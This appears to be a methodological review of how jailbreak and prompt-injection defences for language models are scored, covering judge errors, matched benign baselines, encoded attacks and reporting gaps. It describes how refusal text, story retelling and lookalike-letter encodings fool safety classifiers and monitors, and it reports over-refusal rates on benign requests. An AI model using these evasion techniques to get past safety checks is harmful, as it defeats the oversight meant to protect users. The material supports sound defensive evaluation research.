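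Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both kinds of error on 596 responses from HarmBench, each labelled by three people. By majority vote, about 45% were harmful. Gao then added the sentence "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that request" to the start of the harmful responses that each judge had correctly flagged, without changing the rest of the text. The false positive rates and ASRs below are calculated from Gao's published figures.

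| Judge | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Measured ASR | Verdicts reversed by the refusal sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% | 0.4% (1 of 263) |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 65% | 13% | 36% | 39% (68 of 175) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 17% | 1% | 8% | 83% (39 of 47) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 6% | 1% | 3% | 88% (14 of 16) |

The attack success rate for the same responses ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The refusal sentence alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's rate from 36% to about 25%, assuming the judge's other verdicts stayed the same, so a defence that only taught a model to apologise before complying would look moderately successful.

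Two of the reversal rates are based on small samples of 47 and 16 responses. The prompted judges are small open models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, which may explain part of their low sensitivity. Larger models may well do better. The judges also received only the first 512 tokens of each response, so they could miss harmful content that came after a long introduction.

Gao recommends trained classifiers over prompted models for scoring, but not all classifiers are as resistant as the HarmBench classifier. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four classifiers on 100 responses, half of them harmful. They had a language model retell each response as a story, and a person who labelled the stories without seeing the original labels agreed with every original label. Separately, they added paragraphs of refusal text after the original responses, or both before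 and after them.

| Harmful responses missed | Original | Retold as a story | Refusal text after | Refusal text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 28% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 8% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original responses, at 93%, but it missed every harmful response once refusal text followed it. High accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to how a judge handles responses that mix harmful content with refusals. The HarmBench classifier did better, but it still missed 94% of harmful responses when Eiras and colleagues made the added text very long. ShieldGemma, Google's guard, missed fewer harmful responses when refusal text was added at the end and more when it was added at both ends, so an evaluator could not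 have predicted whether refusal text would raise or lower the number missed.

Gao and Eiras and colleagues edited these responses themselves, and no defence produced them. But models also give such responses without editing. InternVL3, for example, refused some encoded requests and then partly helped with them.

### Accuracy on the disputed responses

Published accuracy figures for judges range from about 50% to more than 90%, mostly because researchers test them on different responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports some of the lowest. It compares four judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, with human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models under several attacks. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier correctly labelled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's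 responses to undisguised requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Moving JailJudge's cut-off would not have helped much, since its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.64 across attacks on Llama.

These figures apply only to disputed responses. The researchers first ran an automatic StrongREJECT judge, then asked people to label only the responses it had flagged as harmful, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up their budget. This removed most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The figures therefore do not mean that judges do no better than guessing on a normal mix of responses, and they cannot show how many harmful responses the StrongREJECT judge missed.

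Judges are more accurate on some victim models' responses than on others'. This matters for ablations because a judge may also be more accurate on an undefended model's responses than on a defended one's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test any defences, but it says that Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to produce meaningless text in response to unsafe requests, could make judges less accurate.

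*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found much higher accuracy on human-labelled responses from two other collections. Five of the six judges it compared used the same 27-billion-parameter model, in a version without safety training so that it would not refuse to judge. The sixth was the HarmBench classifier. On a collection of 400 responses that included refusals, JADES, which divides the request into weighted sub-questions, was right 92.3% of the time and the StrongREJECT rubric 89.5%. These two judges also came first and second on 330 harder responses that included no refusals. JADES's developers also created the 400-response collection, so its result there should be treated with caution.

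A judge prompted for one overall verdict did worse on the 330 harder responses, 73 of which people had labelled successful. Mu's figures imply that the judge flagged 85 responses, 55 of them correctly, so it wrongly flagged 30 and missed 18. Its ASR was still close to the true value, at 26% against 22%, because the 18 misses offset 18 of the 30 false flags. A defence that affected only one kind of error would change the gap between the measured and true ASR.

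### A defence whose benefit the scorer missed

The clearest documented case comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. An attacker plants a document that supports a false answer, and a simple scorer counts the attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the response. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) examined TrustRAG, a defence against such documents, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one source. An audit then checked whether the responses endorsed the false answer or only mentioned it.

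| Change after adding TrustRAG | String matching | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that stopped succeeding | 20 | 16 |
| Attacks that started succeeding | 20 | 6 |
| Net reduction in successful attacks | 0 | 10 |

TrustRAG had no net effect when scored by string matching. However, in 14 of the 20 supposed new attack successes, the defended model named the attacker's answer in order to question or reject it. These responses were safe, but they argued against the false answer instead of leaving it out, so string matching counted them as attack successes. In the formula, TrustRAG lowered *h* and raised *f*. It also caused six real failures, which remained after the audit.

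That scorer looked for the attacker's words rather than refusal phrases. Failure First, a project that tests AI systems for unsafe behaviour, reported the same fault in a scorer it had used, which relied on keywords and refusal phrases. In March 2026 the project tried ten attack scenarios on three models, with and without a one-line safety instruction in the system prompt. The keyword scorer counted 15 successes in 30 without the instruction and 12 with it. A language model that graded the same responses counted 10 and 2.

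According to the account, the instruction made models discuss an attack at length before declining it, and the keyword scorer counted the discussion as compliance. Some models also refused in the format the attacker demanded, by returning valid JSON with the action set to "refuse".

The hidden benefit can be split roughly into two parts if the language model's grades were right and the keyword scorer caught every real success. On those assumptions, the scorer wrongly counted 5 of 20 harmless responses as successes without the instruction (25%) and 10 of 28 with it (36%), and the true fall was 27 points. With a constant false positive rate of 25%, the measured fall would still have been only 20 points, because a defence that works leaves more harmless responses for the scorer to misclassify. The rise to 36% removed another 10 points.

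This evidence is much weaker than that from the TrustRAG audit. It included no human labels, and no difference between conditions was statistically significant after correction. The account also claims that regrading revealed a benefit on the most permissive model, but the regraded ASR on that model was 10% both before and after the one-line instruction was added.

### Checking the judge in both arms

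The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of responses from each arm without knowing which arm a response came from. Both arms need sampling because the judge's precision, the share of measured successes that are real, can differ between them. For the second invented defence, precision is 92% without the defence (36 of every 39) and 25% with it (9 of every 36). Gao recommends multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision. Doing so separately for each arm gives 36% without the defence and 9% with it, close to the true 40% and 10%. Applying the undefended arm's precision to both gives 36% and 33%, which again hides most of the benefit.

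People also need to label responses that the judge counted as failures. In the example of the first invented defence, the judge makes no false positives, so its precision is 100% in both arms and the correction leaves the false halving of the ASR in place. Only a sample of the supposed failures would reveal that the judge had missed more harmful answers in the defended arm. With both error rates known for an arm, an evaluator can solve the formula for the true share:

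h = (measured ASR − f) ÷ (s − f)

Small samples make these corrections imprecise. If people label 50 measured successes in the second defended arm and find a precision of 25%, the 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 37%, so the corrected ASR could be from 5% to 13%. That range is still narrow enough to show a large fall from 36%.

*Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for defences against web content that distorts AI-generated answers, comes close to this standard. Its researchers used the same judge, Claude Opus 4.6, with the same instructions for every defence. Two people labelled 50 responses per model. The judge's agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.74 and 0.87, at least as high as the 0.73 between the two people. But the researchers balanced the sample by model and by verdict rather than by defence, so the judge could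 still make more errors on one defence than on another despite the good overall agreement.

Human labels also contain errors. When two people checked 80 of the verdicts that Gao's edits had reversed, they disagreed about five, and in two of those five cases the refusal sentence had misled one checker. All 80 responses still contained the harmful content.

A second judge is cheaper than human labels and helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first, as a phrase list and a content rubric tend to. Researchers should publish each judge's results separately. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, report the average of two judges in their main results. If one judge's ASR fell from 40% to 10% and the other's rose from 20% to 30%, the average would fall from 30% to 20% and hide the judges' disagreement about whether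 the defence helped. Agreement does not prove that judges are right, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which its judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

Scoring harm separately from refusal removes some of the ambiguity. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) uses one classifier for unsafe content and a separate detector for refusals, so an apology followed by instructions can count as both unsafe and a refusal. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* uses one judge with four labels, including one for responses that neither comply nor refuse, and counts a response as a refusal if it withholds the harmful help. These schemes depend on the judge applying the definitions, and the results of Alloula and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it will.

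The judge also has to be independent of the defence. If the same automated grader served as both judge and output filter, it would block every response it counted as harmful, so the measured attack success rate would be zero even if the grader missed some harmful responses. For example, if 40% of responses were harmful and the grader caught 90% of them, 4% of all responses would be harmful and still get through. Wang and colleagues relied on people to judge responses for this reason in their study of bomb-making jailbreaks.

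When there is little money for labelling, people can start with the requests whose verdict differs between the arms, as in the TrustRAG audit, where those 40 cases produced the whole measured effect. A random sample of the unchanged cases is still necessary, because the judge may have scored a request the same way in both arms and been wrong in one. For example, it may have counted both a harmful answer without the defence and a harmless answer with it as successes.

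## Two matched baselines: one exposed an artefact, one added its own

A study needs a benign arm even if its judge makes no mistakes, and that arm can be misleading if its requests differ from the harmful ones in anything except harm. The earlier matched comparisons held one known quantity fixed, such as a detector's false positive rate, the order of the tools or the length of an added text. Two studies from 2026 had to match whole sets of requests. One used its matched set to show that a high refusal rate under encoding was weak evidence of safety. In the other, the procedure that created the matched set gave every text the same opening, which made the set easy to recognise.

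### Encoded requests and the missing benign arm

An encoded-prompt test checks whether a model's safety training still works on requests that look unusual. The tester takes harmful requests, changes their characters or notation by a fixed rule, and puts each one into a template that identifies the text as encoded. The published result is usually the share of requests the model refused or answered. A high refusal rate may mean the model recognises harm in encoded text, or that it refuses anything in that format.

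Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, told these explanations apart by encoding harmless requests as well. They used JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same theme. Their main encoding replaces some letters with lookalikes from another alphabet. Sending both sets plain and encoded gives a two-by-two table, shown here for Llama-3.1-8B:

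| Requests refused by Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | Encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 92% | 99% |
| Benign | 10% | 99% |

*Discrimination* is the difference between the two refusal rates:

discrimination = harmful refusal − benign refusal

If a refusal counts as an alarm, discrimination is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The encoding reduced Llama's discrimination from 82 points to 0. A test that sent only the harmful requests would make Llama look slightly safer, because its refusal rate on them rose by 7 points.

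The results for all four models follow, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Requests refused | Harmful, plain | Benign, plain | Harmful, encoded | Benign, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% (85–96) | 10% (6–17) | 99% (95–100) | 99% (95–100) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% (85–96) | 11% (6–19) | 91% (84–95) | 30% (22–40) |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% (89–98) | 16% (10–24) | 93% (86–97) | 48% (38–58) |
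| Mistral-7B | 38% (29–48) | 1% (0–5) | 91% (84–95) | 63% (53–72) |

On encoded harmful requests, the four models' refusal rates are within 8 points of each other. Four identical models would differ by more than 7 points about 5% of the time, so this spread is barely distinguishable from chance. On encoded benign requests, the rates are spread over 69 points. Llama has the highest refusal rate on harmful requests and the lowest discrimination, while Qwen's discrimination is still 61 points.

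The encoding made Mistral refuse far more harmful and benign requests alike, without making it any better at telling them apart. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 38% to 91%, which would look like a success if a defence had produced it, but refusals of benign requests rose even more, from 1% to 63%. Discrimination, the gap between the two rates, went from 37 points to 28, a fall small enough to be chance.

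Refusing text in disguised letters may be sensible, because few ordinary users send it. Zhang and colleagues take no position on that, and argue only that a score should distinguish a model with 61 points of discrimination from one with none. Difficulty reading the harmless requests in particular does not explain why models refused them, since each model could decode the harmless and harmful sets about equally well, with a largest difference of 10 points.

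The size of the effect depends on the encoding. When requests were written in mathematical bold characters instead, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of benign ones, and Qwen refused 86% and 9% respectively. Mistral refused every request in both sets, but it could not read those characters, so its result does not show whether it recognises harm.

### Separating the template from the letters

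The encoded runs differ from the plain runs in both the letters and the template around them. Zhang and colleagues therefore added runs that put the template around unaltered requests. On Llama, the template alone raised benign refusals from 10% to 83% and accounted for 67 of the 84 points of discrimination lost in that experiment. On Qwen, the template reduced discrimination by only 2 points, and altering the letters reduced it by another 25.

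No arm of the experiment alters the letters without also adding the template, so the experiment measures the effect of the letters only with the template in place and cannot show whether the two interact. The template arm also falsely describes ordinary text as encoded. Some of Llama's refusals may be a reaction to that contradiction, which would not arise in a real encoded prompt.

### A training effect that harmful requests did not show

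Leaving out the benign arm can also hide a real improvement in an ablation. Tülu 3's developers released the model after each of three training stages, so the effect of the later stages can be measured. Between the first stage and the last, refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change of five requests that was not statistically significant. Refusals of encoded benign requests fell from 79% to 48%. Discrimination, the gap between the two rates, therefore rose by 26 points, from 20 to 46, with a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 38 for the rise. If only harmful requests had been tested, the later stages would have appeared to have no effect or to do slight harm.

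The plain requests guard against the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that training progressively repaired the damage from encoding. Zhang and colleagues drew that conclusion in an earlier analysis without plain requests, and later withdrew it. Discrimination on plain requests rose by 25 points over the same stages, from 55 to 80, and encoded text remained about as far behind as before. The later training reduced unnecessary refusals in general.

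### Faults in their own judges

Zhang and colleagues report no attack success rates because their judge counted 61% to 70% of responses to plain benign prompts as successful jailbreaks, even though those prompts contained no attack. On harmful prompts, the attack success rate it measured was within 1 point of 100% minus the refusal rate. The judge was detecting whether the model had complied, whatever the request. A test without benign prompts would not have exposed this, because complying with a harmful request often is a successful attack.

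Their separate refusal judge had a different fault. Models sometimes respond to encoded text by copying it, and the researchers had told the judge to count this as a refusal. When they gave the judge 1,500 texts, each containing only an encoded request, it labelled all of them refusals. A model can therefore get a high safety score by copying encoded requests, without declining any of them.

The researchers then recalculated discrimination without the echoes, and withheld any result that moved by more than its margin of error. The results with lookalike letters passed this check on all four models, but those with two other encodings failed it on three. The check removes echoes but not irrelevant responses. Two other language models labelled a sample of responses, and classed an estimated 63% and 49% of the judge's refusals as echoes or irrelevant. "Refusal" in this study therefore includes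 many responses in which a model failed to engage with the request.

Six of the twelve faults that Zhang and colleagues list in their methods made models look safer. They think faults typically have this effect, because a broken test tends to record no successful attacks, and nobody has a reason to look for an error behind a good result. The runs on Agent Security Bench that never reached the model scored 0%, which fits that explanation.

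The two arms also need the same definition of refusal. *DoubtProbe* (2026) uses separate judge instructions to check whether responses to attacks give harmful help and whether responses to benign requests withhold harmless help. These criteria are reasonable for two separate rates, but subtracting one rate from the other would mix a change in the model's behaviour with a difference between the criteria.

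### Matched controls with the same opening

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, tested monitors that decide which requests a language model should answer. They needed harmless requests that asked for exactly the same functionality as the original requests, not just ones that shared a theme. They had language models rewrite the originals in harmless contexts and kept a rewrite only if the answer to it passed the same functional tests. The main set had 11,393 of these matched controls.

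Every control began with the same 162 characters, which appeared in none of the originals. These characters opened a passage of background text, with a median length of 1,887 characters, that came before the request. Four of the monitors used judges that read only the first 400 characters. In 2,488 of the 2,491 controls in the test set, those 400 characters contained only background, so the judges could separate controls from originals without reading the request.

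The researchers measured this separation with the AUC. They then deleted the background passage and a closing instruction from the controls and reran the scorers with the same settings.

| Scorer | AUC with the added text | AUC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Word and character patterns | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Similarity to stored requests | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Clusters of similar requests, with a judge | 1.00 | 0.50 |
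| Summary of earlier requests, with a judge | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Earlier requests and task descriptions, with a judge | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Granite Guardian, a general guard | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Records of requested functions, with a judge | 0.44 | 0.54 |

Almost all of the separation came from the added text. The clustering monitor's AUC of 0.50 is less informative than it looks, because its judge gave 2,529 of 2,533 edited texts the same score. The judge ranked almost none of the texts, so the AUC is not evidence that it compared them and found them alike.

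Sun and colleagues report that the scorers could still recognise what kind of functionality a request was for after the template was deleted. Five of the eight scorers separated requests for the tested functions from unrelated traffic with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, although most of the published figures appear to come from the unedited texts. They also caution that removing the template does not show how the monitors would behave on natural traffic.

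If the researchers had treated the originals as attacks and the controls as harmless, a monitor that recognised the opening would have seemed to tell them apart almost perfectly. Real users do not begin their requests with those 162 characters, so this apparent accuracy would have disappeared in use. The main experiments avoided the problem by using each text in turn as the request to block and as a harmless control, so recognising the opening gave a monitor no advantage.

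### Testing whether two arms match

A researcher can look for such problems before running any defence by listing everything that differs between the arms apart from the variable under test, including source, author, length, format and opening words, and then training a classifier on those features alone. If the classifier can tell the arms apart, a defence or judge could do so too, without responding to harm. The classifier has to be too simple to understand the requests, because a capable one might succeed by recognising the harm itself.

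In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on TruthfulQA, a benchmark in which models choose between a true answer and a false one. Their classifier used six features of the answers, such as length, the number of negations and the share of hedging words. It had no access to the questions, yet it labelled 68.9% of answers correctly and had an AUC of 0.715.

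Many tests take harmful prompts from one collection and benign ones from another, so a difference in source is easy to overlook. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to distinguish 300 harmful prompts in AdvBench from 300 benign ones in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The paper acknowledges that the classifiers may have used source, topic or phrasing. This is plausible, because a similar classifier in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy.

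The choice of measure also matters, because a rule that can't tell safe steps from unsafe ones can still get a high F1. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, examined 731 recorded agent steps, 525 of them unsafe. Labelling every step unsafe gives an F1 of 0.836 on that set, but a balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the share of safe steps correctly allowed) of 0.5. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + discrimination) ÷ 2, so 0.5 means no discrimination.

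A comparison can fail the trivial-classifier test even when the difference between its arms barely affects the result. The matched requests in the encoding study fail because length alone separates harmful from benign with an AUC of 0.65 (the harmful ones averaged 86 characters and the benign ones 74). But when Zhang and colleagues compared requests of similar length, discrimination on the encoded prompts changed by at most 2.4 points.

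Demirkiran and Ernstberger ask three questions, each stronger than the last. They ask whether a cue predicts the labels, whether a guard's decisions are associated with the cue, and whether changing only the cue changes those decisions. In one dataset, a pair of tags marked text from outside sources. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a guard, blocked 74% of safe steps with the tags and 0.4% of those without. Rewording the tags on 32 safe steps lowered blocking by 17 percentage points, while a placebo edit that changed only spacing lowered it by 3.

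The 74-point association was therefore a poor estimate of the effect of changing the tags' wording. The edit replaced the tags instead of removing them, and the new tags marked the text as untrusted more plainly, so the edit changed the meaning as well as the wording. For GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model tested the same way, the association was 10 points and there was no average change after the edit.

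### Why fixing one difference can create another

Sun and colleagues matched the function of the requests, but their rewriting added the shared opening and made the controls longer, with a median of 1,763 tokens against 1,303 for the originals. JailbreakBench matches themes but not length. A researcher could remove the difference in length by choosing longer benign requests, but if those were mostly pasted documents, the arms would differ in format instead.

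This happens because the features of real text are correlated, so selecting or editing texts to balance one feature also changes others. Researchers therefore need to rerun the trivial classifier after every correction, on all the listed features and not only the one they just balanced.

Namjoo and colleagues lowered the AUC on TruthfulQA to 0.528 by dropping the question pairs that contributed most to the leak, which left 476 of 790. The remaining questions may be less typical of the subject, because the benchmark covers common misconceptions and a true answer often needs a negation. Rewriting the answers would keep every question, but somebody would have to check that each new answer was still true or false as labelled. Rewritten safety prompts also need their labels checked, because a small edit can make a harmless request harmful or a harmful one harmless.

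An AUC near 0.5 means only that the classifier could not tell the arms apart using the listed features. A classifier based on length cannot detect that one arm has more questions about medicine, and at first nobody had a reason to list the opening 162 characters as a feature. Reading a few texts from each arm exactly as the judge receives them, after any cutting, would probably have revealed those characters quickly.

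### Harmless requests that resemble real traffic

A benign test set is too easy if it contains only ordinary requests. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two prompt-based defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, refused fewer than 1% of standard reasoning, mathematics and coding questions. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble unsafe ones, the undefended model refused 12%, and the defences refused 8 and 16 percentage points more. A jailbreak detector in *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) also separated harmful from harmless prompts less well when JailbreakBench's benign requests replaced routine ones. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* suggests training defences on benign examples that look like attacks but differ in intent, though it leaves open how this would affect the trade-off between stopping attacks and staying useful.

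Testing on difficult requests alone is not enough either. Sun and colleagues found settings for one retrieval-based monitor that blocked no more than 1% of the matched controls but 43% to 63% of ordinary traffic. If 5% of a service's harmless requests resemble the controls, and a monitor blocks 1% of those and 50% of the rest, it blocks 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 50%, or about 48%, of all harmless requests. A matched set tests whether a defence responds to harm instead of appearance, and a sample of real traffic shows how often it would block users' harmless requests. Sun and colleagues therefore set separate limits of 1% for matched controls and 0.5% for unrelated traffic.

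The benign arm also has to be free of attacks. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) measured task completion alongside attack success, and reports "90%+ over-refusal" for Llama Guard 4. That figure is the share of failed trials that were refusals. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 of the 90 trials in the guard's arm failed, and 18 of those failures were refusals, so 20% of all trials in that arm were refusals.

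Even 20% is not a false positive rate, because all 3,510 trials in the study contained an injected instruction. A guard that blocked a document stopped the user's harmless task, but it may have classified the document correctly. Running the same tasks on the same documents without the injections would measure the false positive rate. However, those documents are synthetic. Pai notes that real company documents are longer and denser and mix authoritative language with facts, so a guard's false positive rate could be quite different on real documents.

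## What defence papers disclose, and what disclosure cannot fix

Sun and colleagues' matched controls all had the same opening, which a reader could have spotted by looking at the texts as the judge received them. But readers can check such texts only if researchers publish them. Researchers also need to publish the detector's threshold, the judge's instructions and what "off" means for readers to check them, and each of these can change a result.

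### Reporting in 19 layered defences

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined how papers on 19 layered defences measure and report the contribution of each part.

| Practice | Defences out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Removes or isolates parts to measure their contributions | 16 |
| Puts a different model in a stage | 5 |
| States fully what happens to a removed stage's inputs | 1 |
| States this in part | 3 |
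| Replaces a stage's verdicts with a constant | 0 |
| Gives the share of attacks among the inputs reaching a later stage | 0 |

Of the 16 papers, some removed one part from the full defence, some tested each part alone, and others added parts one at a time. These methods can give different figures for the same part when its effect overlaps with another part's, so readers need to know which method a paper used.

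Some of the omissions shouldn't be counted against all 19 papers. In six of the defences, every stage checks all the inputs meant for it, so every input still gets a decision when a stage is removed. The meaning of "off" matters most in the seven defences that send only uncertain or suspicious inputs to a later stage, as BARBICAN does. Of those seven papers, one defines "off" fully and another defines it in part. Three of the 19 papers don't state how inputs move between stages, so a reader can't tell whether the meaning of "off" matters for them.

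The researchers found 12 of the 19 defences through keyword searches of the web and the preprint server arXiv, and the other seven through a search with fixed queries and inclusion criteria. One of the 19 is their own defence, CASCADE. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped screen the literature and code the papers, and the researchers checked its work. They describe the set as a sample, not a systematic review. A few coding errors wouldn't change the overall pattern, but the exact counts are less certain.

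Reporting is also incomplete in the wider field. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, checked 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security for nine common faults. Two reviewers judged each paper independently, then discussed their differences. Every paper had at least one fault, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the faults present. In more than a fifth of the papers, a reader cannot tell exactly which version of a model produced the results, a fault called model ambiguity. The papers date from 2023 and 2024, and many use language models to find or repair software bugs, so these rates may not hold for current work on defences.

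Beyer and colleagues find problems in datasets, implementation details and judges. Some papers test as few as 40 prompts from a larger collection, and many explain poorly how they chose them, so anyone who wants a fair comparison has to rerun every baseline on a new selection. Storing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's weights at lower numerical precision cut the GCG attack's success rate from 77% to 71% with the same template. When the researchers scored more than five million responses with two common judges, the results differed by up to 25% for particular attacks.

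They also give the case against stricter standards. Small test sets make research faster and cheaper and can still reveal large effects, and other areas of machine learning have advanced despite flawed measures. These are good reasons to tolerate some noise, but not to leave out a template or threshold, which takes almost no effort to publish.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of guards against jailbreaks, object that guard evaluations concentrate on blocking attacks and often overlook false positives and computing requirements. They report a *pass guardrail rate*, the share of attacks that the guard lets through, alongside the ASR. For a guard that checks inputs, the difference between the two is the share of attacks that passed the guard but produced no harmful answer. WildGuard let through 72 of 100 code-encoded requests to InternVL3, and 48 of those 72 produced harmful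 answers, so the other 24 failed at the model.

### One prompt field for two different texts

A test of an encoded attack needs the plain request as well as the encoded text, because the judge has to decide whether the response fulfils the plain request. A test program with a single prompt field cannot store them separately, and this limitation inflated the results for WildGuard and ECSO.

Zhang and colleagues, who measured that inflation, read the released code of four other test programs and a benchmark to see whether the same error could occur there. The benchmark, a widely used collection of image jailbreaks, stores the plain request and the text sent to the model side by side, without marking which is which. One defence's code stores the plain request with every example of one attack but never reads it. A second defence checks only the model's output, so it cannot make the error. A detector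 keeps the two texts in separate fields and documents what each is for, as Zhang and colleagues recommend to fix the error.

The abstract overstates the findings when it reports the same structural gap throughout the audited code, since the error cannot occur in one program and another already has the fix. The audit also found no other published result that the error had inflated, so the only confirmed case is the paper's own measurement of ECSO. These findings are good evidence that the error is easy to make, but not that it is common.

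Reusing the released code would not expose this error. A second team that ran the same single-field program would get the same low ASR for the same wrong reason, and the agreement would look like a successful replication.

### What each disclosure makes possible

Some checks need only the published records, while others require running the defended system again.

| Published item | Possible from the records | Still needs new runs |
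|---|---|---|
| Exact template and every prompt as sent | Check that the arms match | Results under another template |
| Threshold and the data used to choose it | Check that the test data did not set it | Rates at another threshold, without raw scores |
| Raw detector scores with labels | Compare detectors at the same FPR | Scores on new inputs |
| Guard's exact refusal message, with responses | Separate guard blocks from model refusals | Model's answers to blocked prompts |
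| Judge's version and instructions, with responses | Repeat the scoring or try another judge | Responses from a changed defence |
| Meaning of "off" | Identify which ablation a figure describes | Most other meanings of "off" |
| Result for each request | Run paired tests and find disputed cases | Results for other requests |

The exact prompts sent to a model can reveal faults that its responses do not. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, a check of stored prompts showed that 100 supposed variations of an attack were one identical prompt sent 100 times.

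Results for individual requests also keep readers from assuming that no response can be both a refusal and harmful. With WildGuard in front of InternVL3 and the code encoding, 62 of 100 responses counted as refusals and 48 as harmful. Subtracting both totals from 100 to find how many responses were neither would give −10, because some were both. The individual labels show that 13 were both and 3 were neither. Across all the runs that Zhang and colleagues counted this way, 259 of 5,000 responses were both.

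Zhang and colleagues published unusually complete records. Anyone can recompute every table from the stored judgements on an ordinary computer, without querying a model. The stored responses can also be rescored. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* reused the responses from 40 runs to compare four judges. But rescoring could not show how ECSO would respond to the encoded text, because ECSO had received the plain request in the stored runs, so Zhang and colleagues had to run those tests again.

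A reader can use the records of BARBICAN's normal run to work out what would happen if its arbitrator always answered "malicious", by marking every input that reached the arbitrator as blocked. Testing a constant "benign" answer requires a new run, because that answer activates release rules whose decisions the normal run did not record for every input. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran each configuration live because replaying stored decisions would have held fixed the rules whose response they wanted to measure.

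They recommend three additions to any ablation of a stage that receives selected inputs:

1. Report the share of attacks among those inputs, how many inputs a benign verdict can release, and how many of those are harmless.
2. State whether "off" means that the inputs go through, get blocked or follow a fallback, and which final states count as a block.
3. Run the stage with every verdict fixed at "malicious" and again with every verdict fixed at "benign". If a stronger classifier is available, test that in the stage as well.

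The additions need at most three runs beyond the usual deletion run. These take little time and compute for a gateway that classifies prompts, but could take much more for an agent that needs hours to finish a test.

Readers can sometimes answer the question from the source code, without running the defence. SafeHarness, another of the 19 defences, sends an input to a language model only when a fixed text pattern matches. Its code then sets the detection flag if either the pattern matched or the model classifies the input as an attack. Since the pattern has already matched, the model's classification can never change the flag. However, the model also rewrites the text that the agent receives, and measuring that effect would require a full test.

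Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş have released a cleaned copy of BARBICAN's source code, which they had previously withheld. The copy lacks 13 of the gateway's 118 stored texts for licensing reasons, so a new run will give results similar but not identical to the originals. Readers therefore still need the original records to check the published figures.

### Gaps in detailed records

Even a detailed record may not show what a run tested. Zhang and colleagues stored the settings of every defence, but some runs also had an extra system message, which the software stored elsewhere. In other runs, prompts that put the request only in an image had the same label as prompts that also put it in the text. When they grouped runs by the obvious settings, the attack success rate appeared to drift by 43, 44 and 51 points between collections. Once they separated the conditions, repeated runs differed by 0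 to 10 points.

Recording the code version has a similar weakness. Every run in the study stored a version identifier, but the researchers had uncommitted changes in their working copy each time, so the identifier identifies only the code they started from. They acknowledge this and treat the released archive as the authoritative code.

A complete record also doesn't let researchers retest a model that its provider has withdrawn. In tests with the plain request, ECSO seemed to reduce the ASR on Gemini 2.0 Flash from 60% to 21% with one encoding and from 60% to 25% with another. Google retired the model before the researchers could repeat those tests with the encoded text, so how much of either reduction was real will probably remain unknown.

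Fixing a random seed makes a run repeatable, but the result can still depend on what the seed happened to select, such as the order of the tools on Agent Security Bench. Jailbreak tests usually use greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most probable next token, because it gives nearly the same response every time. Beyer and colleagues point out that real chatbots normally sample from several likely tokens, so a model that refuses under greedy decoding may still give harmful answers to some users. Repeating an ablation under greedy decoding can therefore confirm a defence's effect on that one response without showing its effect on the other responses users might get.

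### How many settings the researchers tried

Publishing every detail of a chosen test doesn't reveal how many others the researchers ran before choosing it. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tried 36 settings of an attack that teaches a model a secret code and then sends it a harmful request in that code. Against Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 81% of 100 requests, the average across all settings was 16%, and the worst setting never succeeded. A paper that described only the best setting could be accurate in every detail and still give a success rate about five times the average.

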